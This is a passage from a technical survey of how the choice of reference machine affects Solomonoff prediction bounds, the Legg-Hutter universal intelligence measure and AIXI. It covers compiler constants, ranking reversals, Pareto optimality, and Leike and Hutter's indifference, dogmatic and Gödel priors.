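2^−c · 2^−K_U(μ) ≤ 2^−K_V(μ) ≤ 2^c · 2^−K_U(μ).

A compiler constant of 10 bits can raise or lower an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, and one of 300 bits can change it by a factor of about 2 × 10^90. Both count as constants because neither depends on the environment.

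The universal mixture, the average of all environments under these weights, obeys a similar rule. Solomonoff's version for sequences shows why. Suppose a universal machine reads random bits from a fair coin, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Sequences with short programs come up more often, since any particular 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024. With probability 2^−c, the first c tosses given to machine V spell out the interpreter for U, and V then treats the remaining tosses exactly as U would. So M_V(x) is at least 2^−c times M_U(x), for every x.

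Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare this construction with two others. Leonid Levin's version averages all the environments directly, without coin tosses. It allows any positive weights that add up to no more than 1, provided a program can approximate them from below. The other definition is looser still, admitting any prior that a program can approximate from below and that gives each sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability any competing prior gives it.

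Mathematicians already knew that Solomonoff's and Levin's priors agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove that the two constructions yield exactly the same set of priors. The looser definition admits more priors. A machine that runs a random program may print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 always add up to less than the probability of x. Under the looser definition, the two sides can be equal at some point, for instance if the prior gives the first bit a probability of exactly one half for 0 and one half for 1.

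Because the match is exact, choosing a reference machine for prediction is the same decision as choosing weights. For any list of positive weights that a program can approximate, however odd, there is a universal machine that has those weights. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that the weights 2^−K and the coin tosses need not give the same mixture on a single machine. The two mixtures agree only up to a constant factor, so the weights 2^−K measured on U may match the coin-toss prior of some other machine.

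Wood and colleagues add that the standard proofs of good prediction use only the looser property. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) sees this as a reason to doubt that the theory supports Occam's razor. The predictor succeeds because it gives every computable possibility a reasonable share of probability, and he does not see what a preference for short programs adds to that.

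### Why a constant is good enough for prediction

Solomonoff's predictor processes a sequence one bit at a time. After the bits x, it assigns the next bit b a probability of M(xb)/M(x). If it always predicts the more likely bit, and the sequence is computable with complexity K, it makes at most K errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* also cites this bound.

The proof uses the probability that the mixture assigns to all the bits seen so far. This probability starts at no more than 1 and never rises. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, the mixture had given the actual bit a probability of one half or less, so the probability of the whole sequence falls by at least half. After E errors, it is at most 2^−E. But it can never fall below 2^−K, because the mixture includes the true sequence with weight 2^−K, and the true sequence agrees with every observation. Hence E is at most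 K.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a finer version that also counts hesitant correct guesses. It adds up, over all time, the probability that the predictor withheld from the bit that actually came:

Σ (1 − M(next bit | bits so far)) ≤ K · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K.

The proof uses the inequality 1 − p ≤ −ln p. The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the running total from the previous argument, and that total is at least 2^−K. The formula is exact for a mixture with weights 2^−K. For the coin-toss version, Hutter replaces K with the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence without having to stop.

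On another machine the complexity is at most K + c, so the predictor for that machine makes at most K + c errors on the same sequence. A bad choice of machine can lower the correct hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of up to 2^c, but each error at least halves the total weight of the remaining hypotheses, so the choice adds at most c to the error bound, however long the sequence is. This result requires that the predictor sees the correct answer after every guess and that its guesses do not affect what comes next. Neither condition holds for an agent, and no comparable theorem exists for AIXI. In Υ, no later observation corrects the weights, so the factor of 2^c carries over directly to the scores.

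*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* makes the stronger claim that a new machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. Strictly, the proof shows this only for the upper limit on the number of errors. If the predictor for U makes no errors on a sequence with a complexity of 100 bits, the one for V may still make up to 100 + c. Sterkenburg uses *log loss*, which does allow a guarantee about actual performance. The loss is one bit when the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. Since M_V(x) is at least 2^−c times M_U(x), the total loss on V exceeds the total loss on U by at most c bits on any sequence.

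Suppose a sequence has a complexity of 100 bits on U, and the compiler constant is 300 bits. The table shows what the error limit guarantees over different stretches.

| Number of predictions | Correct on U, at least | Correct on V, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 999,600 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Over a million predictions, using V instead of U lowers the guaranteed accuracy by only three hundredths of a percentage point. Over 50 predictions, the limit is useless on either machine because it allows more than 50 errors, while tossing a coin would get about 25 right. For some numbers of predictions in between, only U gives a useful guarantee.

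The limit is also about as good as any predictor could achieve. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* calls it tight in a certain sense, and Hutter mentions a counting argument to the same effect. Averaged over all sequences that start with n arbitrary bits and continue with zeros forever, any predictor gets half of the first n bits wrong, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. A program for such a sequence needs little more than those n bits, so any predictor makes a number of errors proportional to K on most of these sequences.

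The limit on errors is weaker for sequences that involve chance. Even someone who knows the true odds will make an average of L errors on them. Solomonoff's predictor will make more, but by Hutter's bound the square root of its expected number of errors exceeds √L by at most √(2K ln 2). Suppose K is 100 bits and the person who knows the odds gets 250,000 out of a million predictions wrong. The limit for Solomonoff's predictor is then about 262,000 errors. On a machine where K is 400 bits for the same environment, the limit is about 274,000, so the 300 extra bits raise it by about 12,000. As the number of predictions grows, this increase still shrinks towards zero as a share of the total, because it grows only with the square root of L.

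### Where the guarantee runs out

The compiler constant is fixed for any two given machines, but it has no upper bound across all pairs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges that for any string, however complex, some universal machine produces it from a one-bit program. If two machines are fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence, Sterkenburg notes, its complexities on them can differ by any amount.

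Authors also differ on what counts as a small constant. Hutter regards a length of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30 (about a billion), but not 2^500. A predictor with an endless sequence ahead of it could in principle make up for a billion extra errors, but it is harder to accept a weight that is wrong by a factor of two to the power of a billion.

For short sequences, a small constant is enough to reverse a prediction. Suppose that on U the shortest program for endless zeros has 6 bits, and the shortest for ten zeros followed by endless ones has 12. After ten zeros, and counting only these two candidates, U's predictor favours another zero by 64 to 1. Let V be a machine that prints ten zeros and then endless ones if the first bit of its program is 0, and runs the rest of the program on U if the first bit is 1. Endless zeros now take 7 bits and the other sequence takes 1, so after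 ten zeros V's predictor favours a one by 64 to 1. Yet V is universal, and no sequence's complexity differs by more than 11 bits between the two machines.

If the eleventh bit is a zero, V's predictor has made one error. The special program is ruled out and the two predictors agree from then on, as the theorem leads one to expect. This later agreement doesn't help anyone who needed only the eleventh bit. Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler "can be arbitrary". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* grants that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some reference machine predicts that continuation. Both works suggest lengthening the sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it, which treats the choice of machine as a question of prior knowledge.

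A longer sequence does not remove the problem entirely, because the limit applies to the total number of errors and not to when they occur. After a million 1s, Solomonoff's predictor gives another 1 a probability very close to 100%, but slightly lower than it gave after 982,093. For this sequence, the probability of a break after n 1s is roughly 2^−K(n), and K(n) is smaller for a million because it is a simpler number than 982,093. Which numbers are simple depends on the reference machine, so these drops in probability may occur at different points on different machines. They cannot be both frequent and large, because the probabilities of a break have a finite sum.

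Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. These sequences must be uncomputable, because on a computable sequence each predictor becomes almost certain of the correct next bit. Anyone who believes that the world is computable can therefore disregard them.

### Predictors that only approximate the ideal

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but a neural network trained perfectly on sequences from many sources would become the mixture of those sources. To approach the universal mixture, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train networks on the output of a universal machine running short programs. Real training always falls somewhat short of perfect, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how this affects the guarantees, including the one against a change of machine.

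The shortfall, η, is the trained predictor's extra log loss in bits compared with the exact mixture, totaled over the length of a sequence and averaged over the sequences that the training weights produce. The measure of performance is squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each symbol, summed over the symbols and over time. Guessing 50–50 on a bit that is certain gives a squared error of one half.

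Averaged over environments drawn with the training weights, imperfect training adds at most 0.69 η to the squared error. In a single environment it can add on the order of η · 2^K, a bound that Li and Teng prove is tight. They do this by making the predictor worse where doing so barely raises η. Suppose the mixture gives the opening of some sequence a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million. If the predictor guesses 50–50 for the 1,048 bits after that opening, η rises by no more than a thousandth of a bit, because the training data almost never contain the opening. But in the environment that produces this sequence, all 1,048 predictions are no better than chance.

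A change of reference machine makes some rare environments common. If the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, the weights differ by at most a factor of 4^c. The base is 4 instead of 2 because Li and Teng rescale each set of weights to add up to 1, and the rescaling can contribute another factor of 2^c. For a predictor trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's, they show that the extra squared error is at most of the order of

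c + 4^c · η.

The first term accounts for the error from having the wrong machine, and it is as mild as in the classical theorem. The second appears only when training is imperfect. At c = 10, the factor 4^c is already about a million. The exact form of the bound then gives an extra error of at most 14 if training is perfect, 21 if η is a millionth of a bit, and 941 if η is a thousandth of a bit. An error of 941 is what would result from guessing nearly 1,900 certain bits by coin toss.

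The result holds only if η is finite. This can fail after training on limited data, because the network may give zero probability to something it never saw. Li and Teng handle that case with a weaker measure of the shortfall. The error is measured against the ideal predictor for the new machine and averaged over environments drawn with that machine's weights, so it can be much larger in a single environment. The result gives an upper limit on the average error, and Li and Teng do not show that any particular pair of machines reaches it. Like the classical theorem, the result applies to predictors that observe without acting.

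Li and Teng stress that the guarantee keeps the same form when the machine changes, with constants that depend on neither the environment nor the number of predictions, but they concede that these constants may be large. With the 300-bit compiler from the earlier example, 4^c is about 4 × 10^180. That compiler raises the limit on an exact predictor's errors on a computable sequence by only 300, but it would make the bound for a trained predictor useless at any achievable training error.

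## What a change of machine does to the ranking of two agents

Changing the reference machine multiplies each environment's weight by a bounded factor, which limits how much any one agent's score can change. But the measure is meant for comparing agents, and the ranking of two agents can reverse even when both scores stay within those limits.

### How far a score can move

Let U and V be two universal machines. Let c be the largest number of bits by which any environment's complexity rises in going from U to V, and c′ the largest number by which any environment's complexity falls. Both are finite by the invariance theorem. An environment's weight therefore shrinks by a factor of at most 2^c and grows by a factor of at most 2^c′. The agent's value in each environment stays the same and is never negative, so the whole sum obeys the same limits:

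2^−c · Υ_U(π) ≤ Υ_V(π) ≤ 2^c′ · Υ_U(π).

Suppose agent 1 scores higher than agent 2 on U. In the worst case, moving to V divides agent 1's score by 2^c and multiplies agent 2's by 2^c′. These limits guarantee that agent 1 stays ahead only if its score on U is more than 2^(c+c′) times agent 2's. If c and c′ are both 10 bits, the guarantee requires agent 1's score to be about a million times agent 2's. Rescaling the weights, as Li and Teng do, multiplies every agent's score on a machine by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking.

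Scores rarely differ by such large factors, because even the worst agent gets some reward. One computable environment gives a reward of 1 in the first round, whatever the agent does, and nothing afterwards. If its shortest program on U has h bits, it adds 2^−h to every agent's score, so no score can be lower than that. Every score is also below 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and some of that weight goes to an environment that never gives any reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses two environments of this kind, called heaven and hell, to show that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. No agent's score on U can therefore be 2^h times another's, so the guarantee applies to no pair of agents once c + c′ is at least h.

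In an ordinary programming language, an environment that gives one reward and then stops can be written in a line or two, while an interpreter for another language takes many pages. The interpreter's length is usually the only provable upper bound on c, so the provable guarantee for two ordinary languages is vacuous.

The limits on individual scores guarantee little about rankings, even for very similar machines. If random behaviour scores one half, as Leike and Hutter find natural, no agent can score twice as much as the random agent, because no score reaches 1. A ratio below 2 meets the condition only if c + c′ is zero. The limits therefore cannot guarantee that AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on U, stays ahead of the random agent when the machine changes by a single bit.

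### A two-bit change that reverses the order

A small example is enough to show that the order can change, which the failure of a guarantee does not show by itself. Suppose two agents have the following values in three environments and zero in all others.

| Environment | Weight on U | Weight on V | Value of agent 1 | Value of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
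| C | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On U, agent 1 scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0625 = 0.5375, and agent 2 scores 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. On V, agent 1 scores 0.275 and agent 2 scores 0.5. The shortest program for A has grown from one bit to three, and the shortest program for B has shrunk from three bits to one. No complexity has changed by more than two bits, yet the order is reversed. (Real agents would also earn something from heaven and many other environments, but the order depends only on environments where the two agents differ.)

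Environment C illustrates this. It adds 0.0625 to both scores on both machines, which brings their ratio closer to 1 without affecting which agent is ahead. Heaven does the same. We can therefore get a better guarantee by leaving out every environment where the agents tie. Let G be agent 1's total lead, meaning the sum of its weighted leads over all the environments where it does better, and let L be agent 2's total lead in the same sense. Agent 1 ranks higher exactly when G is greater than L. Moving to V can divide G by at most 2^c and multiply L by at most 2^c′, so agent 1 is certain to stay ahead if

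G > 2^(c+c′) · L.

In the example, G is 0.3 and L is 0.075 on U, and the two values are swapped on V. The ratio of G to L falls from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, which is the largest change the limits allow when c and c′ are both 2. If the ratio had been above 16 on U, no machine this close to U could have reversed the order.

Legg and Hutter expect switching between simple machines to make only a minor difference for highly intelligent agents. By this condition, their expectation would hold if such an agent's total lead over its rivals were many times larger than the rivals' total lead over it. They do not estimate either total for any pair of agents.

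### One environment can decide the score

In the example, environment B has a weight of 1/2 on V, and C still contributes something. Hibbard proved that a machine can make almost the whole score depend on any one environment. He starts with a universal machine U, an environment μ and a number n, and constructs a new machine that treats its programs as follows:

- If the program is a single 1, the machine runs μ.
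- If it starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1, the machine never halts.
- If it starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as U would.

The new machine is universal because it can run every program that U can, with n + 1 extra bits added to each. Since μ has a one-bit program, its weight is 1/2. The other environments had a total weight of at most 1 on U, and each now needs n + 1 more bits, so their total weight is now at most 2^−(n+1). An agent's score is therefore at least half its value in μ, and it exceeds that half by at most 2^−(n+1).

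If μ is chess against a fixed opponent and n is 10, all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048 on the new machine. Suppose Deep Blue's value in chess is 0.9, and the simple learner that Legg and Hutter rank above it has a value of 0.1. On the new machine, Deep Blue scores at least 0.45, and the learner scores at most about 0.0505, however well it does at everything else. If the shortest program for chess on U has 1,000 bits, the complexity of chess has fallen by 999 bits, while that of every other environment has risen by 11. The invariance theorem allows both changes because they are constants.

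A smaller lead requires only a slightly stranger machine. The construction ranks the agent with the higher value in μ first whenever its lead there exceeds 2^−n. For a lead of 0.1, n = 4 is enough, and the new machine then runs any of U's programs with only five extra bits. Hibbard (2014) puts the result more plainly in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the right reference machine lets us determine any agent's intelligence, within an arbitrarily small error, from its value in "any single environment we choose".

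Leike and Hutter give an extreme case in which the environment tests very little. The agent has two possible first actions, one of which leads to full reward forever and the other to none. They build a mixture that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and an ordinary universal mixture the rest. The result is still a universal mixture, since every computable environment keeps some weight. Yet no deterministic agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999, because its first action determines whether it scores near 0 or near 1. Agents that choose their first action at random can score in between, as Leike points out in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An agent that picks the rewarded action with 70 per cent probability scores about 0.7.

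These machines are contrived, but Hibbard notes that every machine has a milder form of the problem. On any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of every agent's score. Simple environments and early rounds count heavily, so a less intelligent agent may take the lead through a few lucky early choices in simple environments. A more intelligent agent may then be unable to catch up by choosing well in difficult environments, which count for so little.

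In his finite version of the measure, Hibbard excludes environments below a minimum size so that a few tiny ones cannot dominate. This would stop a machine from giving half the weight to chess alone, but a machine could still give its shortest permitted programs to a million variants of chess, each with a different opponent, and Deep Blue would again rank higher.

Hibbard also applies the construction to his environment in which AIXI gets no reward for the first n steps and another agent gets full reward. If most of the reward that counts falls within those steps, the other agent can rank above AIXI on a machine that favours this environment. Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, nevertheless expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score highly on every machine, provided that they can train on sample environments before the test. With enough samples,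 an agent could learn which environments the new machine favours. But it would then have adapted to that machine before the test, so we could infer little from its high score about how it would have ranked without training.

Choosing a reference machine is thus very close to choosing a single test. Υ equals an agent's value in one environment, the universal mixture. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that any weighted average of an agent's total reward across environments also equals its performance in a single environment, provided the weights add up to 1 and the total reward always stays between −1 and 1. Hibbard's result shows that for Υ this environment can be almost any computable one.

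Alexander and Hutter suggest in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) that sensitivity to the machine could be an advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. Anyone who wants to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. This is a consistent way to use the formula, but it turns Υ into a method for building tests, and someone has to specify which kind of intelligence a test is for before it can rank a person, a crow and a chess program.

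### Comparisons that hold on every machine

One agent ranks above another on every reference machine exactly when it *dominates* the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A dominant agent scores higher on every machine because each machine gives every computable environment a positive weight. If the other agent does better in even one environment, Hibbard's construction yields a machine that puts that agent ahead.

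An agent that no other agent dominates is called *Pareto optimal*. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. If some agent dominated AIXI, that agent's weighted average would be higher than AIXI's, but AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest weighted average. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and it seemed to be a merit that AIXI had on every reference machine.

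Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when the set of environments includes all the computable ones. Even an agent that always takes the same action is Pareto optimal, as AIXI is. They proved this by constructing *buddy environments*, which reward one agent and punish any rival that might dominate it.

Two players of the Two Coins Game can illustrate the proof. Both guess 2 in the first round, see one head and win nothing. The attentive player then switches to 1, while the stubborn player guesses 2 again. In another environment, the first round always shows one head and gives no reward. The environment then gives a reward of 1 if the player's second guess is 2, and no other reward. The stubborn player's value there is 1 and the attentive player's is 0, so the attentive player does not dominate.

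The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose a rival dominates some agent. The rival must do better in at least one environment, so the two agents must take different actions after the same history, with some reward still to come. The buddy environment replays the observations and rewards of that history. It then gives the maximum reward from that point on if the agent being tested takes the action that the dominated agent would take, and no reward if it takes any other. The dominated agent does better than its rival here, which contradicts the assumption.

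The program for a buddy environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even when the agent it protects is not. The argument therefore covers AIXI. Leike and Hutter add that the environment needs only finitely many internal states, so restricting the measure to finite-state environments would not restore dominance. Legg and Hutter's example of the stranger with the $10 notes works in much the same way, with the stranger protecting the dull player who says "No" in round 13.

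The theorem in this form concerns agents that always react to the same history in the same way. Leike's thesis extends it to agents that act at random, with a small change to the argument. If two such agents have different values in some environment, there must be a history after which they choose their actions with different probabilities. After the earliest such history, each agent must choose some action with a higher probability than the other does, because each agent's probabilities add up to 1. An environment that replays this history, stops rewarding any agent that departs from it, and then rewards only the action that one agent is more likely to choose will give that agent the higher value.

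Together with Hibbard's construction, this shows that a change of machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents whose values differ in at least one computable environment. Each agent has a buddy environment in which it beats the other, and for each of these environments there is a universal machine that gives it half the weight and almost none to all the others. Each agent therefore ranks higher on the machine that favors its buddy environment. Only agents with the same value in every computable environment tie on every machine.

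A change of machine can affect the ranking even when one agent looks like a plain improvement on the other. Legg and Hutter say that their learner that looks two steps back generalises the basic one and can adapt to any regularity that the basic one can, and they conclude that it does better "in general". But it needs a separate record for each recent history, so it has many more records to fill in. If one action is always rewarded and the other never is, the basic learner soon has the evidence it needs. The two-step learner has no record for a new history, so it may have to try both actions again when it meets one. Rewards with a finite total have to dwindle over time, so an agent that learns later collects less. The basic learner could therefore rank higher on a machine with especially short programs for such environments.

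### What remains, and how little it takes

Some statements about rankings remain true when the machine changes, but they concern agents made from other agents. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, then behaves like agent 1 if it lands heads and like agent 2 if it lands tails. Alexander and colleagues show that this mixture's score is the average of the two agents' scores under any weights. No machine therefore ranks the mixture above both agents or below both. Machines may still disagree about which of the two agents is better, and when they do, the mixture doesn't dominate either one. Knowing that the mixture falls between them doesn't tell us which agent ranks higher.

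Hutter offers a more demanding version of Pareto optimality, in which a rival can do better than AIXI in some environments if it does worse in others, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. If the rival does worse in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most the loss multiplied by the weight of the environment where it loses and divided by the weight of the one where it gains. For example, a rival that loses 0.001 in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits can gain at most 0.032 in one with a complexity of 15 bits, because the first environment has 32 times the weight of the second.

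The weights act as exchange rates between environments. On machine U in the earlier example, a gain of 0.1 in A makes up for a loss of 0.4 in B, while on V it makes up for a loss of only 0.025. Dominance requires no exchange rates, but it never occurs between agents. Any comparison that allows trade-offs needs them, and in Υ the reference machine determines them. Leike's thesis shows that balanced Pareto optimality, a stronger condition than Pareto optimality, is equivalent to having the highest Υ, so it provides no independent support for AIXI or for the machine behind it.

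If we rank agents by averaging over many machines, the ranking still depends on a choice, because someone has to set a weight for each machine. A weighted average of the machines' universal mixtures is also just another weighted average of environments. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies such an average for prediction and finds that, if it includes all universal machines, it gives the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

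We can also estimate how much two machines must differ to reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent 1 ranks higher on U, but agent 2 does better by g in some environment with a complexity of k bits. Hibbard's construction then reverses the order for any n with 2^−n smaller than g. It lowers that environment's complexity by k − 1 bits and raises every other environment's by n + 1 bits, so c + c′ = k + n. In the three-environment example, agent 2 leads by 0.6 in B, which has a complexity of 3 bits on U. With n = 1, the total is 4 bits, the same as for the change from U to V.

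For the two coin players, the stubborn player's lead in its buddy environment is 1, so n = 1 is enough and the total is k + 1. The program for that environment has to specify one head, one guess and one reward, so it is only slightly longer than the program for heaven. Agents that first act differently after a short, simple history can therefore swap ranks between machines that are quite close together. If two agents act alike until after a long, irregular history, k will be large for any environment that singles out that history, and this construction needs a much more specialised machine to reverse their ranking.

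## Reference machines under which the ideal agent fails

In the rankings discussed so far, the agents behaved the same way on every machine and only the weights changed. But AIXI takes its prior from the reference machine, so a new machine may also change its behavior, starting in the first round. Genewein and colleagues define AIXI's optimality as the highest expected reward under its own prior, which doesn't cover an AIXI built for one machine and scored on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that such an AIXI can do almost as badly as any agent.

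Leike and Hutter discount later rewards and rescale the total, so that receiving full reward in every remaining round has a value of 1. They construct two kinds of universal prior that make AIXI fail.

### Scrambled actions

The milder construction is for an agent that ignores all rewards after a finite lifetime of m rounds. Suppose the agent pulls either a left or a right lever in each round. Every program for the new machine starts with m extra bits, one for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the machine swaps the levers in that round before passing the action to the rest of the program, which runs as it would on the ordinary machine U.

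All strings of m bits have the same weight. For every program that rewards the left lever in round 1, there is another with the same weight that rewards the right lever and is otherwise identical. The agent's first pull teaches it nothing useful for the second, because round 2 has its own bit. All observations and rewards during the agent's lifetime are therefore equally likely whatever it does. Every policy is optimal, every agent has the same score, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This *indifference prior* brings back the no-free-lunch tie even though the weights are universal.

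The machine has to be built for a particular lifetime and has no programs of m bits or fewer. If the agent lives longer, the tie ends when the extra bits run out. Leike and Hutter see a parallel in Solomonoff's predictor, which may get all of its first m predictions wrong if the shortest program for the sequence has more than m bits. To that extent, the indifference prior shows only that agents have the same weakness as predictors.

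### A threat that the agent never tests

The other construction has no counterpart in prediction. It starts with any computable policy π and defines an environment that behaves exactly like U's universal mixture as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates, its reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives almost all its weight to this environment and the rest to U's ordinary mixture, so it is still universal. Leike and Hutter call it the *dogmatic prior* because it makes AIXI stick to π as if to an ideology.

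The version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the easiest to calculate with, gives the threat weight 1 − ε and the ordinary mixture weight ε. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent has obeyed π so far. If it continues to obey, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so it expects whatever reward U's mixture predicts for π. If it disobeys, it expects no reward with weight 0.999 and at most full reward with weight 0.001, so disobeying is worth at most 0.001. AIXI therefore obeys π whenever it expects more than 0.001 from doing so.

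In the Two Coins Game with fair coins and a reward of 1 for each correct guess, let π be the policy of always guessing 2. This policy wins a quarter of the rounds, while always guessing 1 would win half. The agent sees the coins after every round, so it soon learns that one head is the most common result. But it keeps guessing 2, because it expects a reward of about 0.25 from doing so and at most 0.001 from guessing 1. It would try something else only if a run of losses lowered its expected reward from guessing 2 to 0.001.

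As long as the agent follows π, the threat and the ordinary mixture give every observation the same probability, so the agent's belief in the threat never weakens. The odds are still 999 to 1 after a million rounds. A single win with a guess of 1 would refute the threat, but the agent never makes that guess.

### What this does to the scores

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy so closely that their values differ by less than any chosen margin in every environment. With a discount rate of 0.95, for example, the rounds after 135 contribute less than a thousandth of the total value, so AIXI only has to copy the policy for 135 rounds. There are finitely many histories of that length, and the policy has some positive expected value after each of them, so a small enough ε will make AIXI follow the policy throughout. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy, computable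 or not, is the only optimal one on some machine, because a finite table can store all the moves that matter.

The table lists three results about Υ. AIXI_U is the AIXI built for machine U, Υ_U is the measure defined on U, and δ is any positive number, however small.

| Fixed in advance | What some machine V makes true | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The measure Υ_U | The AIXI built for V scores close to the minimum | Υ_U(AIXI_V) < min Υ_U + δ |
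| The agent AIXI_U | It scores almost 0, while other agents score almost 1 | Υ_V(AIXI_U) ≤ δ and max Υ_V ≥ 1 − δ |
| Any computable policy π | It scores close to the maximum | Υ_V(π) > max Υ_V − δ |

To show that AIXI can score badly on a fixed measure of intelligence, Leike and Hutter start with the agent that minimises reward. This agent is uncomputable, but a table of its early moves is computable, and an agent that follows the table scores almost as badly. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow the table.

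The result about a fixed AIXI does not require a dogmatic prior. The proof reuses the mixture dominated by an environment in which the first action determines the outcome, and assigns the bad outcome to whichever action AIXI_U takes first.

The last row holds even for an agent that does nothing. The dogmatic machine for that policy puts the idle agent near the top by lowering other agents' scores. The dogmatic mixture is the same as the ordinary one while an agent follows π, so π has the same score on both machines. If doing nothing scores 0.2 on U, it also scores 0.2 on the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.001, any agent that acts in the first round scores at most 0.001 there, and no agent scores more than 0.201.

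Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence" and that Legg-Hutter intelligence is subjective. They also show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so they find no objective and non-trivial optimality result left for AIXI.

### Ten bits are enough

Machines that are not very different from U may also do this damage. Leike and Hutter list upper bounds on the compiler constants of their machines, and Leike's thesis adds a third machine. In the table, K is measured on U, and each entry in the middle column also includes a fixed number of bits.

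| Prior | Extra bits U needs to run the bad machine's programs | Extra bits the bad machine needs to run U's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(the axioms of arithmetic) | 0 |

With ε at 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run any of U's programs. A predictor using this machine would incur at most 10 bits of extra log loss. For an agent, 10 bits are enough to enforce any computable policy, as long as the agent keeps expecting more than a thousandth of full reward from it. Enforcing a policy with an expected reward of only a millionth takes 20 bits, so driving AIXI close to the minimum score may require a machine that needs more extra bits to run U's programs.

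In the other direction, the compiler must specify which policy U enforces. This takes many bits if the policy is elaborate, but few if it is to do nothing or always guess 2. Requiring short compilers in both directions would therefore do more to exclude complicated dogmas than simple ones.

The *Gödel prior* requires no extra bits. It targets AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited time. Each program outputs a claimed value, and AIXItl uses the program only if a short enough proof shows that this claim is never too high. The machine in Leike's thesis does what U does while also searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so the two machines always produce the same output. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic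 can't prove its own consistency, so no program passes the check and AIXItl has none to choose from. Every weight in Υ stays the same because the machines compute the same things, and the only change is in what AIXItl can prove about its machine.

### Why experience corrects a predictor but not an agent

A predictor sees the correct answer after each prediction, so a hypothesis that starts with too much weight loses weight if it predicts badly. An agent's hypotheses also predict what would happen if it acted differently, and its observations may never test those predictions.

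Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns the consequences of the actions it takes, and its estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value. In the coin example, it correctly learns that it wins a quarter of the rounds, and it is wrong only about what would happen if it guessed 1.

The agent can therefore fail even at a pure prediction task if its predictions count as actions. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. It will average 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. A dogmatic prior can also keep an agent with several levers on any lever that gives some reward, or keep an agent in a larger environment in any loop that gives some reward.

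This also limits the theorem, cited by Legg and Hutter, that AIXI eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent can. Leike and Hutter point out that no agent meets the theorem's condition for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem does not apply there. According to Leike's thesis, the theorem has caused great confusion because its original statement did not make clear whose history it refers to. AIXI can learn to act optimally from a history produced by a policy that explores enough, but its own history may not contain enough exploration.

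There are two exceptions. AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward. In the example with every third bit, AIXI eventually becomes almost certain that π's next guess is wrong. Obeying is then worth less than ε for that round, and later correct guesses can't make up for it. The agent disobeys and earns a reward, which disproves the threat.

The other exception concerns *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and action determine the odds of what happens next, and the agent can always get back to any state. No mistake is permanent in such a process, which rules out environments that give no reward forever after one wrong move. An agent that uses a mixture of only these processes will eventually act optimally if it looks further ahead as time goes on, because exploration then takes up a shrinking share of its horizon. If the horizon stays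 fixed, a long enough spell without reward deters the agent as effectively as a permanent one, and a dogmatic prior works again. The exception also does not cover AIXI, even in an ergodic environment, because AIXI's prior includes environments with permanent traps.

### A failure on every machine

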